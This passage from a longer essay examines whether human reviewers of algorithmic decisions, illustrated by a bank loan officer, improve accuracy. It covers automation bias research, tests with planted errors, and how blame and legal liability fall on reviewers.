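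The reviewer's advantage may not last. If loan officers regularly find that employers' letters change their minds, the bank has good reason to add the letters to the system, and a language model can read them. Agarwal and colleagues note that clinical histories were missing from their AI partly because of practical obstacles and privacy law, not because software could never use them. Reviewers will probably keep their advantage longest on facts that nobody has written down yet, such as a customer's explanation of why she missed two payments, which an officer can get only by asking her.

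### Can the bank trust the accuracy figure?

The case against overrides depends on the bank knowing how accurate its system is. The bank may be wrong about that, for reasons that affect lending more than physics.

The first difficulty is that some outcomes are missing. A bank learns whether applicants will repay only if it lends to them. Suppose the system recommends refusing 200 applicants, and the officer grants loans to 20 of them, of whom 17 repay. The officer chose those 20 because they looked promising, so the bank can infer little from their results about the other 180. Wrongly granted loans are also easier to spot than wrongly refused ones, because the bank sees defaults but doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

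This gap can be large enough to make a comparison meaningless. In the bail study, nobody could observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Depending on how many of them would have misbehaved, from none to all, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed this down by using the court's almost random assignment of judges to cases, which meant that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The lenient judges' results gave an estimate of what would have happened if the strict judges had released the people they detained. A bank could do something similar by assigning files to officers at random, or it could lend to a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. Without such evidence, a bank's claim that its system is 95% accurate is partly a guess about people it never lent to.

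Records can also be biased. The bail study treated a new arrest as evidence of a new offence, but arrests depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. If the police arrest people from one neighbourhood more readily, an algorithm that learns from arrests will rate that neighbourhood's residents as riskier, and later arrests will seem to confirm the rating. A judge who allowed for this would look less accurate than he was. But the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, which do not depend on police patrols in the same way, so biased arrests are unlikely to explain the judges' poor results in this study, though they could in others.

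The radiologists' results also depend on human judgement. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced specialists as the standard. "Accuracy" in that study therefore means agreement with those specialists, and a radiologist or an AI that noticed something all five had missed would score lower for it.

Conditions may also change after the bank has measured its system's accuracy. If a town's largest employer closes, past repayment records will be a poor guide to whether its former workers will repay, and the defaults may take months to show up. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% during that time. An officer who catches 60% of errors and reverses 10% of correct recommendations made decisions less accurate before the closure, but now makes them more accurate, even though he is no better at his job. This is a good reason to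 have people watch for such changes, but a weaker reason to let them override the system freely in normal times, when the same habits do harm.

Finally, the measure may leave out something that matters. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji responds to the *JAMA* essay with a warning from medicine's long efforts to measure and improve quality. Doctors have traditionally assessed care by its structure and process as well as its outcomes, and a score on written cases covers only part of this. The head of the American Medical Association made a related point in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), insisting that physicians have to stay involved because health care is delivered to people. That may be a good reason to keep a doctor, but it does not show that the doctor's overrides will make diagnoses more accurate.

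These objections make the system's accuracy less certain, but they don't show that the reviewer is any better. The loan officer learned his job from the same incomplete records, and he doesn't find out what happened to the people he refused either. In the physics tests, correcting the standard made the AI look better, not the humans. Justifying the loan officer's overrides would require some reason to think that a particular flaw affects him less than it affects the system.

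A flaw in the target can provide such a reason. Suppose a customer would repay her loan in full, but only by falling behind with her rent. The bank's records would count the loan as a success, and a system that predicts repayment would recommend it. An officer who asks about her rent and refuses the loan may spare her serious harm, but by the bank's measure he has made an error. If the bank wants officers to make such refusals, it has to record what happens to customers as well as to its money.

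## Why do reviewers go along with the machine, and when is that a failure?

A loan officer whose overrides usually add errors has a good reason to follow the score. But an officer may also follow it because he has stopped checking the files, has only five minutes for each one, or has to write a justification only when he disagrees. The bank's records may look the same whatever his reason.

Justified deference means following the system because the reviewer has good reason to think it more likely to be right. Automation bias means following its recommendation even when the available evidence shows that it is wrong. Suppose the score counts missed payments that belong to another customer with the same name, and the applicant has sent a letter that proves it. An officer who has the letter and still refuses her because of the score shows automation bias. If she sent no letter and nothing else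 in the file reveals the mistake, an officer who trusts the score also wrongly refuses her, but his deference may be justified.

Counting the wrong recommendations that a reviewer accepted is therefore not enough to identify automation bias. It also matters what he could have noticed.

### Automation bias, from aviation to language models

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency (relying on automated advice) from bias (adopting the advice without checking it independently). They explained both by how people divide their limited attention.

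Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A loan officer makes an error of commission if he refuses a good customer because of a faulty score, and an error of omission if he overlooks a forged payslip because no warning appeared on his screen.

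The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two reasons why people follow incorrect advice: they overlook signs of an error, or they regard the system's judgement as superior to their own. The second reason is a problem for the bank in the running example because its system does judge better on average. The officer is right to believe this, but the belief can still lead him to ignore a letter that he should have acted on.

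*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, takes the clearest experimental estimate of how much reviewers defer to AI from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

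The radiologists had the images in front of them, so they could have found evidence against the wrong suggestions. The experiment shows that even experts can be swayed by wrong suggestions. It doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic, because almost a third of the suggestions in the main part of the test were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient depended on the answers.

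Physicians may be no more likely to accept bad advice from a machine than from a colleague. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about as much under either label.

Language models give arguments along with their advice. In a 2026 trial, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. For one group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on half the cases, and these physicians reasoned significantly less accurately than those who received sound advice. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which did not fully protect them from the bad advice. The course may have helped somewhat, but as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group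 for comparison.

Reviewers may also become less willing to admit uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and even when people had an incentive to be accurate. For the loan officer, "I don't know" is often the useful answer, because it would lead him to call the customer or ask for another document.

### What happens without feedback

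Reviewers could learn from experience when to trust a system, but only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model and answered those five again. In the first experiment, the model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the conversations before the last one.

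When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful model 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, rates the researchers treat as equivalent. Trust was high from the start and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes.

This may not be automation bias in the strict sense. Each question had two possible answers, and a separate group of 90 students got 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing. People who find a question that difficult have some reason to listen to an assistant, but they had no way to discover that this one wasn't worth listening to.

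The loan officer gets no such feedback on refusals, so his trust in them could stay high whether or not it is justified. Refusals are also the decisions customers most need protection from.

### Attention when errors are rare

Suppose the officer handles 40 files a day. If the system is 95% accurate, he will see about two wrong recommendations a day. At 99.5%, he will see about one a week, and he may not be able to recognise it from the file. Each improvement makes careful reading less rewarding, so his attention is likely to fade even if he has enough time and wants to do the job well.

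In a 2026 eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammography cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone but 39% when they had the AI, according to Sánchez. The readers apparently took the absence of a prompt to mean there was nothing to find.

The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so their study does not measure how attention declines as errors become rarer. The frequent errors may even have kept the readers more alert than usual.

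The study also does not show that AI made screening worse overall. In a randomised Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, which Sánchez also reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two people. The image-reading workload fell by 44%, and cancers that surfaced between screenings did not increase. The two results are compatible because readers can get worse at finding the few cancers the AI misses while the AI finds many that they would have overlooked. This is a good trade-off for an organisation that cares about the total, but it means that readers provide less protection in the cases where the AI fails.

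### Short interviews and the cost of disagreeing

Polish job centres offer an unusually detailed example of reviewers at work. From 2014 to 2019 they used a profiling tool that sorted unemployed people into three groups. About a third went into the lowest group, which in practice got almost no support. The tool calculated the result from the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor asked the remaining questions in an interview. The counsellor could then change the result.

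Counsellors changed the result in only 0.58% of cases, according to Labour Ministry data cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a result at least once, so many knew they could. But they had little time. In 2014 each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, and interviews that December lasted an average of 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took at most four minutes.

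Disagreeing also took more work than agreeing. A counsellor who changed the result had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, while one who accepted a wrong result did not have to explain anything. The software displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it registered every change. If the justification took five minutes, one override would add as much time as another interview.

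In interviews for a later study, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), many of these counsellors were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the reluctance to policy and to working conditions in the job centres. A reviewer who thinks a result is wrong but confirms it to avoid trouble has a different problem from one who trusts the tool too much. More training in the tool's weaknesses would do little for the first reviewer, who already knows about them.

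The counsellors also exercised a good deal of judgement that the 99.42% agreement rate does not capture. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" when she thought the main problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" when she thought it was personal hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest group, whatever the automatic score. Some of these judgements disadvantaged the unemployed person, who could not appeal any of them.

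Spanish police had a similar choice when they used VioGén, the risk tool for domestic violence. According to *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a 2018 book from Spain's Interior Ministry, the officer answers a questionnaire, sees the automatic result, and then either accepts it or chooses another risk level and gives reasons. Officers accepted it about 95% of the time, but that figure comes from a 2014 study of an early version of VioGén. The government announced a major overhaul in January 2025 (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025).

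People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same 95% figure, and neither follows from the figure alone. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) infers that officers were delegating their agency to the system, and mentions another researcher's suggestion that they question it less when their workload rises. The ministry's book presents the system as an aid to officers who have investigated the case in depth and can correct the result when they know better.

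The comparison with Poland suggests that the duty to justify overrides doesn't fully explain how often reviewers go along with the machine. The Polish counsellors and the Spanish officers both had to give reasons only when they disagreed with it, yet the officers disagreed more than eight times as often. The officers may have known their cases better than the counsellors, who had five minutes, or VioGén may have made more obvious mistakes. The published rates aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

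### Does working with AI erode skill?

A reviewer who can no longer judge a case without help has little choice but to agree with the machine. The best-known evidence of this loss of skill is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors performed colonoscopies, searching the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), according to Sánchez.

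Nobody assigned the examinations to the two periods at random, so differences in patients or the season could explain part of the drop. The study also doesn't show whether the loss lasted.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before they used the AI and 27.2% after they lost access to it. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but kept no significant advantage afterwards when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

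For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are consistent with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall, with a wide margin of error. The Norwegian trial is evidence against a loss that large, but it can't exclude a smaller one. It also counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding smaller polyps.

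Neither study measured whether doctors became more likely to agree with the AI. Colonoscopists also still do the examination themselves, so they get more practice at finding polyps than a loan officer who only confirms scores gets at judging applicants. Loss of skill is a plausible cause of the loan officer's agreement, but the evidence for it is weaker than for automation bias or the burden of justifying an override.

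### Do explanations make reviewers more careful?

An explanation might help the officer notice when the system is wrong, or it might just convince him that it is right. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can increase undue reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the system's answer is easier than working it out alone.

If the software lists three missed payments in March as the reason for a low score, the officer can check the March statement in a minute. If the customer paid, he has a good reason to depart from the score. But if the reason given is that her spending resembles that of people who default, he would need the records of thousands of other customers to check it. Without them, he can only judge whether the reason sounds plausible. Even in the first case, he can't tell from the explanation whether three missed payments should count so heavily.

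Many explanations are less informative than they look. Sánchez notes that software often calculates an approximate explanation after making the prediction, and that different methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. An officer who reads a convincing explanation may trust the score more without getting better at telling right scores from wrong ones.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse when the model's response was biased, and showing them the model's reasoning and analysis did not reduce the effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, so the study is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

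Jones and colleagues found that full conversations with a model were much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer it recommended. Arguing for the truth gave the model a clear advantage only among participants who were already very confident in their own answer, which suggests that discussion did not generally help people recognise good advice. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. The model had instructions to argue for a particular answer, which a bank's software would not normally have. Still, a loan officer who can question the system at length may come away more convinced without having checked anything.

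The most useful explanation for a reviewer is therefore one that points him to a fact he can check in the file. Checking it can show that the system used the wrong data, but is much less likely to show that the system drew the wrong conclusion from the right data. An accurate system is usually better than the reviewer at drawing those conclusions anyway.

### Why the agreement rate cannot settle it

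If the bank's system is 95% accurate, a perfect reviewer agrees with it on 95% of files, while a reviewer who accepts every decision without checking agrees on all of them. Their agreement rates are only five percentage points apart, and the other reviewers in the table show that ranking reviewers by agreement rate can also be misleading.

| Reviewer of 1,000 files | Agreement rate | Overrides | Overrides that are right | Errors that remain |
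|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamp | 100% | 0 | none | 50 |
| Careful officer who usually defers | 99% | 10 | 9 | 42 |
| Perfect reviewer | 95% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Officer who overrides at random | 95% | 50 | 2 or 3 | about 95 |
| Officer who catches 60% of errors but reverses 10% of correct recommendations | 87.5% | 125 | 30 | 115 |

The perfect reviewer and the random one agree with the score equally often. The officer who disagrees most looks the most independent but leaves the most errors. The careful officer, who reads everything and departs from the score only when he finds a strong reason, agrees with it only one percentage point less often than an officer who always follows it.

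The override rate has some use because it limits how many errors reviewers could have openly corrected. If the Polish tool put 5% of people in the wrong group, counsellors who changed 0.58% of results openly corrected at most 12% of its mistakes. This calculation gives only an upper limit and requires an independent estimate of how often the tool was wrong. It also doesn't show whether the counsellors could have recognised the remaining mistakes.

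### Tests that can tell reviewers apart

The bank can use its logs to detect the most obvious rubber-stamping, such as an officer confirming a refusal without opening the payslips. The logs are less useful for detecting an officer who opens every document but takes nothing in. To find out whether evidence would change his decision, the bank has to give him evidence and see how he responds.

The bank could do this by planting errors. It changes an ordinary file so that, for example, the system uses a monthly income of 2,300 euros while the payslip shows 3,200. It then checks whether the officer notices, and corrects the file before the customer receives an answer.

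An officer who catches 60% of planted errors has about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of missing five in a row, while a rubber stamp misses all five every time. If one in ten of the bank's officers is a rubber stamp and the rest catch 60%, an officer who misses five in a row has about a 92% chance of being a rubber stamp.

The result is less clear if some officers are merely weak. An officer who catches 20% of errors would miss five in a row about 33% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the misses are independent. If all five errors concern income and the officer never checks income, the bank has in effect tested him only once.

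The planted error must leave evidence in the file. If the bank secretly lowered a customer's score and changed nothing else, an officer who justifiably trusts the system would accept the false score, as would an officer who rubber-stamps scores, and the test would wrongly fail the first officer. If the payslip contradicts the data, the first officer has no good reason to ignore the contradiction and should act on it, while the second should miss it. The bank must also include unaltered files, because an officer who overrode everything would catch every planted error.

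A second test is to record the officer's judgement before he sees the recommendation. Suppose his first answer differs from the system's on 200 of 1,000 files and his final answer differs on only 10. He changed his mind 190 times, which nobody could tell from the final agreement rate of 99%. Chanda and colleagues used this design in their study of skin diseases.

A change of mind can still be either bias or justified deference. If the system is more accurate than the officer, he should give way on most of these 200 files, so the bank has to look at the 10 where he still disagreed. He is distinguishing well between cases if those files contain a wrong income or a relevant letter, but not if they seem arbitrary and he gave way on other files that contained such evidence.

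First answers also let the bank track how well its officers judge without help, and so detect a loss of skill. *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide first can reduce undue reliance too. But it takes time, and an officer who expects the system to prevail may enter the first thing that comes to mind. It also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who gave their own analysis first scored no higher than those who saw the AI's first.

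The accuracy of overrides helps distinguish careful officers from those who override at random, but it can't be used to assess a reviewer who never overrides, and it takes a long time to measure for one who overrides ten times a year. Testing reviewers with planted errors is faster, but it only measures whether they catch the kinds of mistakes that someone at the bank could imagine.

### Is an officer who defers still involved?

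An officer can reasonably defer to the system in two very different ways. He may read each file for facts the score does not reflect, find none, and follow the score because its record is better than his. Or he may stop reading the files after learning from the bank's figures that his overrides do more harm than good.

If the figures are right, the officer who stops reading may decide just as accurately and in less time. His deference is justified as a general policy, but it makes him a rubber stamp, whether or not he sees himself that way. He takes no part in the decision about a particular customer, and her letter could not change the outcome because he would never read it.

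The officer who reads is still involved when he defers to the system, because strong enough contrary evidence would change his answer. Whether he is right to defer depends on how his judgement compares with the system's. The regulators' criteria determine whether the law counts this involvement as meaningful.

After two thousand sound recommendations, the reviewer may skim past a wrong income figure even though he believes he would notice it. He would call himself a careful reader, and his colleagues would probably agree, until he missed a planted error.

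If the system comes to use every document in the file better than the reviewer can, the file may no longer contain any fact that should persuade him to depart from the system's judgment. Reading the file, however carefully, would then no longer involve him in the decision in any practical sense.

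## Who is blamed when a reviewer approves the machine's mistake?

The loan officer's name is on every refusal he confirms, even if he couldn't have found anything wrong with it. Suppose he follows a score that counts another customer's missed payments, and nothing in the file reveals this. The customer knows only the name of the officer who signed her letter, but several people helped cause the mistake, including the clerk who merged two records, the team that built the score, and the manager who decided how many files an officer handles in a day.

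### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this position after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can protect the technology in a similar way. People blame the operator, who had only limited control over what happened, and still regard the system as sound.

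One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error. It later emerged that a clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks and that the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

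In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the plane's nose when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. Elish also notes that, under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be at fault.

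Her most recent case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but that the safety driver might face charges.

Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and the safety driver may have been watching a video. She objects that the blame was out of proportion to their control. She writes of aviation, "While control has been effectively distributed, responsibility has not scaled accordingly."

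Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. The accidents also became public only after nearly two years, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident.

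### From the cockpit to the loan desk

Much of this applies to the loan officer. American aviation rules give the pilot final authority over the aircraft, no matter how long the autopilot flies it. A bank's procedures may likewise give the officer the final decision, even if he rarely departs from the score. As with certification, if the bank considers its system safe because an officer can always override it, then every wrong decision becomes an officer's failure to override.

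But the pilots had less than five minutes to understand what was happening, while the officer can usually put a file aside and call the customer. He therefore has less excuse than they did for missing something a call would have revealed. His wrongful refusals are also harder to notice than a crash. If a pattern emerges, it will probably do so slowly, through complaints or an audit. As with the Therac-25, this gives investigators time to look beyond the person who signed.

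Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who could not make the reactor safe with a single command, the loan officer can grant any loan with a click. But if the system judges better than he does, he has no way to tell which of its recommendations to reverse. His power to reverse them looks like full control to an outsider, so people may blame him more readily than they would blame someone struggling with a jammed valve.

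### What the reviewer stands to lose

The officer can follow the system or override it, and on any file the system may be right or wrong.

| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **He follows it** | A correct decision that nobody notices | An error he shares with the system. He can cite its good record, but others may ask why he missed the mistake |
| **He overrides it** | An error that is his alone, and the file shows that the system advised otherwise | A correct decision, for which he gets credit only if somebody finds out |

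Suppose he cares only about avoiding blame. Let *F* be the blame for following a wrong recommendation, *O* the blame for overriding a right one, and *p* the probability, in his view, that the system is wrong on this file. Following the system costs him *pF* on average and overriding it costs him (1 − *p*)*O*, so he overrides when:

*p* > *O* / (*O* + *F*)

To make as few errors as possible, a reviewer should override the machine whenever he thinks its recommendation is more likely wrong than right. A reviewer who wants to minimize blame will do this if mistaken overrides and mistaken agreements are blamed equally. If a mistaken override brings three times as much blame, he will override only when he thinks the recommendation is more than 75% likely to be wrong, so he will confirm one that he thinks is 60% likely to be wrong.

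If a reviewer is blamed three times as much for following a mistaken system as for overriding a correct one, he overrides whenever *p*, the probability that the system is mistaken, is above 25%. He will therefore reverse a recommendation he thinks is 70% likely to be right. A well-meaning bank could cause this by disciplining every officer who confirmed a wrongful refusal. Its officers would override more often, but if they judged the probabilities correctly, most of the extra overrides would be mistakes.

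In lending, it also matters which mistakes people discover. Suppose they discover every default but only one wrongful refusal in twenty, and blame the loan officer equally for each mistake they discover. He will then override a recommendation to refuse only if he is more than about 95% sure that the customer will repay, but he will override a recommendation to lend if he sees more than about a 5% risk of default.

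Fear of blame thus makes the reviewer follow the system's refusals and override its approvals. On the earlier figures, the bank breaks even on a customer with a 90% chance of repaying, so he turns away some people whom even a bank interested only in profit would accept.

### How people judge doctors who disagree with AI

Which kind of mistake brings more blame depends on how other people judge it, and most of the experiments on this concern doctors.

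Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of the jurors sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI. Half did so when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it.

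The radiologist therefore fared much worse after contradicting a correct system than after agreeing with a mistaken one. It is less clear whether agreeing with a mistaken system left the radiologist any better off than using no AI. If the researchers divided participants evenly among the five conditions, each had roughly 260 people, and a gap of six percentage points between two groups of that size could easily be due to chance.

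Jurors were more lenient when they knew about the AI's errors. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, and jurors knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that people otherwise tend to think AI gets everything right. Citing the AI's error rate will probably become a weaker defence as systems improve, because a low error rate makes it harder for a radiologist to justify contradicting the system.

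In a follow-up study, published in March 2026, the researchers varied when the radiologist looked at the scan. All 282 participants, acting as jurors, read that the AI had correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but that the radiologist had found no bleeding and the patient had suffered irreversible brain damage. The preprint abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow* reports that 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist looked once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist looked once without the AI and again with it.

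A bank that records its officers' first answers to detect rubber-stamping may therefore also protect them from blame. But the radiologist who looked twice was wrong both times. The second reading made the radiologist seem more careful, but the patient suffered the same harm. It is also unknown whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026), which is the situation a reviewer is in when approving a machine's mistake.

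Grayson Baird, a co-author of the follow-up, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because others will hold it against them if they are wrong. Patients then face anxiety and follow-up tests as a result of this caution. The same pressure to agree arises in the table when *O* is larger than *F*.

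*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compares how people judge doctors who accept AI advice and doctors who reject it. Participants read about a cancer patient whose doctor had consulted the hospital's AI system about a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

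When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups judged a doctor who rejected the advice more harshly than one who accepted it. The average ratings were 4.74 and 5.45 among 1,202 American adults, 4.73 and 5.24 among 1,358 German adults, and 5.31 and 6.03 among 248 German doctors. But rejecting that advice also meant giving the patient an unusual treatment, so these figures do not isolate the effect of disagreeing with AI.

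Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of disagreeing with the AI. Among the Americans, disagreeing lowered a doctor's score by 0.42 points for either dose, from 5.45 to 5.03 for the standard dose and from 5.16 to 4.74 for the non-standard one. The effect was less consistent among the Germans.

When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting the advice about equally. Following accepted medical practice can apparently make up for disagreeing with the AI. A loan officer might have a similar defence if the bank's written lending rules supported his override.

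The German doctors' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts in malpractice cases, whereas American courts often use juries. But these doctors worked at four university hospitals and may not resemble the experts courts appoint. Tacconelli and colleagues also tested only one story, and they collected their data in 2023 and 2024, so attitudes may have changed since.

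### How people judge a lender's employee

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on lending with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. The team had made a mistake, ranging from wrong file numbers to discrimination against applicants, and the story did not reveal which partner had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility between the two partners on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the employee was entirely responsible.

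For the wrong file numbers, onlookers gave the employee an average of 65 points when the partner was an AI and 54 when it was a colleague. People who imagined themselves as the employee also took more responsibility when they worked with an AI, though one might have expected them to use it as an excuse. In the first experiment, which concerned discrimination, they gave themselves 48 points with an AI partner and 41 with a colleague.

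Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to participants seeing the AI as less free than a human partner to choose its actions. This perceived difference in autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect in the experiment that measured it. These employees worked jointly with the AI and did not review its recommendations, so the figures may not apply exactly to the loan officer. He would probably be held even more responsible, since he makes the final decision.

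Advice from a machine also seems to be a weaker excuse than advice from a person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants held people who followed AI advice more responsible than people who followed human advice, though they did not punish them more. The officer may also be blamed more because he carries out the decision. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes scenarios in which a human told an AI to make money, or an AI told a human to, and the one who was told decided to hack banks. Participants blamed the one who did the hacking more than the one who gave the instruction.

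These experiments suggest that a mistaken override usually brings more blame than a mistaken agreement, which would push reviewers towards agreeing. But reviewers who agree can still be blamed. Half the jurors sided with the patient even when the radiologist and the AI had made the same mistake. The participants were judging fictional people, and none of these studies measured how much real reviewers change their decisions because they fear blame.

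### The bank is liable, but the officer may still pay

As the controller, the bank answers to regulators and data subjects for the decision. The Dutch authority fined Uber and German courts ordered SCHUFA to pay damages, but neither Uber's investigators in Kraków nor SCHUFA's staff were penalised in those rulings. Article 82 lets people harmed by a breach claim compensation from the controller or from a company that processes data on its behalf. A controller can escape liability by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage, but a bank could hardly prove this by blaming its own employee.

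A wrong prediction does not by itself breach the GDPR. A customer who would have repaid may have no claim under it if the officer reviewed her file properly. But if he approved the refusal without a real review, and the bank had no legal ground for an automated decision, the refusal breaches Article 22.

The bank therefore benefits from showing that the officer had real influence over the decision. But the stronger its evidence, the more the mistake looks like his. His training record, his authority to grant the loan and his note that he had examined the file help the bank make its case to the regulator, but a manager can use the same evidence against him in a disciplinary hearing.

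Professionals may be more exposed to personal lawsuits than bank employees. In the hypothetical malpractice cases, the patient sued the radiologist personally. The loan officer is more likely to face a warning, a lost bonus or a reputation for poor judgement. A court that orders the bank to compensate the customer does not protect the officer from any of these.

### Reviewers who only appear to decide

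Blame also depends on who appears to have made the decision. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) ask whether a human has meaningful influence over individual cases and whether a human appears to have it. Either can be true without the other.

In "faux automation", people do work that seems to come from a machine. Social media users may think software removed their posts when human moderators did much of the work, so they blame the software for human mistakes. In "skeuomorphic humanity", a person appears to decide but has no real influence. (A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older object, like a phone camera's shutter click.) Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of a vehicle registration clerk who rejects a digital insurance card and has no authority to make an exception.

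Someone who faces such a clerk may waste effort on an appeal that cannot succeed. At the bank, a customer who believes an officer judged her application may not think to demand the human intervention the law provides after an automated decision. The public also cannot easily debate whether machines should decide on loans if every refusal appears to come from a person.

Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), as cited by Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, describes such a person as a "human fig-leaf". He makes an automated decision look human, and he is the obvious person to blame when something goes wrong.

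An officer can gradually lose influence over decisions as the bank's system improves and leaves him less to correct. He keeps his title and still signs the letters, so customers continue to believe that he decides. They will probably blame him as much as before.

### When is it fair to make the reviewer answer?

Having a named person answer for a decision can still be valuable. Elish herself considers it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice. A customer can ask the officer what he looked at and show him a letter he missed. An officer who knows he may have to explain a refusal also has a reason to read the file first. He can do all this without controlling the score or predicting repayment better than it does.

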